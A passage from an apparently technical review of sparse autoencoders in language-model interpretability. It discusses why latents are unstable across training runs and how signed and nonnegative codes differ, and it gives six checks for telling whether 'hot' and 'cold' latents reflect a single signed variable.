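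The main directions spanned by the unstable latents in one run also captured most of the unstable atoms in other runs, so these latents were not random noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with data built from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, where each data point was the sum of eight directions. Twenty of the directions lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but those in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. The runs therefore find the same region of activation space but different atoms within it. Tiling can have the same effect, since a curve can be tiled equally well in many ways.

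Signed codes would not remove this disagreement between runs, which also appeared with the signed SAEs in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. Allowing negative codes also adds an ambiguity, because an atom d with code z gives the same reconstruction as −d with code −z. The recovery theorem of Wang and colleagues assumes nonnegative codes to rule this out.

The right measure of agreement between dictionaries depends on whether codes can be negative. Wang and colleagues average the ordinary cosine between matched atoms, which would penalize two signed dictionaries that differ only in the signs of their atoms. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses the absolute cosine, which for nonnegative codes would count a "hot" latent in one run and a "cold" latent in another as the same feature. The absolute cosine is suitable for checking whether two runs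 found the same line, and the ordinary cosine for checking whether they found the same latent.

### How to check a conclusion

Suppose an SAE has a "hot" latent and possibly a "cold" one, and a researcher wants to know whether the model has a single temperature variable. The first three checks below use the existing SAE, and the last three require training a new one.

1. **Look for opposite atoms and merge them.** If two atoms have a cosine near −1 and their latents are never active together, replace the codes z₁ and z₂ with z₁ − z₂ on one shared atom. A good reconstruction proves little here, because merging two equally strong features at a cosine of −0.95 loses only 2.5% of their squared length. It is more informative to plot the merged value against an independent measure, such as the temperatures stated in the text. A steady rise through zero suggests one signed source, while a relationship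 on only one side suggests two separate features. This search misses split sources whose atoms are tilted.

2. **Measure negative projections in the residual.** The residual e is the part of an activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. In Dorrell's objective, using more of a latent with atom d pays off only while d·e exceeds λ, so with ideal codes d·e is never above λ. It can be far below −λ, because only a negative weight could make use of that. Many such values mean that no atom covers the opposite side of d. (TopK has no λ, so the largest positive projections have to serve as the comparison.) The uncovered side may belong to the same source or to an unrelated feature, and only the tokens involved can help to tell which. Dorrell also shows that an optimal dictionary can leave a source in the residual if it varies widely while each latent is off, so a missing latent is weak evidence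 that the model lacks the concept.

3. **Intervene in both directions.** Raise the "hot" latent, then lower it below zero. If lowering it on a neutral token makes the model write about cold, the model can use both sides of the line. Mayne and colleagues point out that the effect may depend on the starting activation, since the same vector could remove heat from a hot token and add cold to a neutral one. It is therefore worth starting from hot, neutral and cold tokens. Success still doesn't prove that the two sides are opposites, because unrelated features on one line could pass too.

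A failed intervention may only mean that the latent has little influence on the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) found that latents which clearly track particular input words are rarely the ones that promote those words in the output. The paper scored each latent by how much raising it promoted the words its atom favours. Dropping low-scoring latents increased a steering score from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. A researcher should check a latent's score before concluding anything from a failed intervention.

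4. **Move the bias.** Fix the decoder bias at the average activation of neutral texts and retrain. If a "cold" latent appears, the old bias was hiding that side. If none appears, the model may not distinguish cold from neutral, or the dictionary may be too narrow. The result depends on which texts the researcher considers neutral.

5. **Change the base rate.** Retrain on text in which cold is more common, or less. If the latent switches from "hot" to "cold", the training text determined which side got a latent. This check is useful only for sources that are rarely neutral, because otherwise the bias stays at neutral. A change of text can also bring in new topics that affect the dictionary. Running the old SAE on the new text is no substitute, because its bias stays where it was and its labels may no longer apply, which Dorrell's off-distribution test can help to detect.

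6. **Retrain with signed codes at half the width.** Keep L0 the same, and train a nonnegative SAE at half the width as well, to separate the effect of the sign from that of the width. If "hot" and "cold" still have separate latents, the constraint probably did not cause the split. If one latent now covers both, a single variable is possible, but the blinded audit found that signed latents usually join unrelated features. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* therefore treats the share of latents active on both sides as a measure of how the SAE uses its capacity. It says that this share is neither a lower nor an upper bound on how many features come in opposite pairs.

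The retraining checks need a baseline because latents can disappear even between runs with identical settings. In the main experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, the average latent had about a 25% chance of being absent from another such run. If a quarter of the latents disappear after one retraining with signed codes, allowing negative values may not be the cause. A researcher should first train several SAEs with the original settings, and attribute a lost latent to the new setting only if it appears reliably in those runs and is missing from several runs with the new setting.
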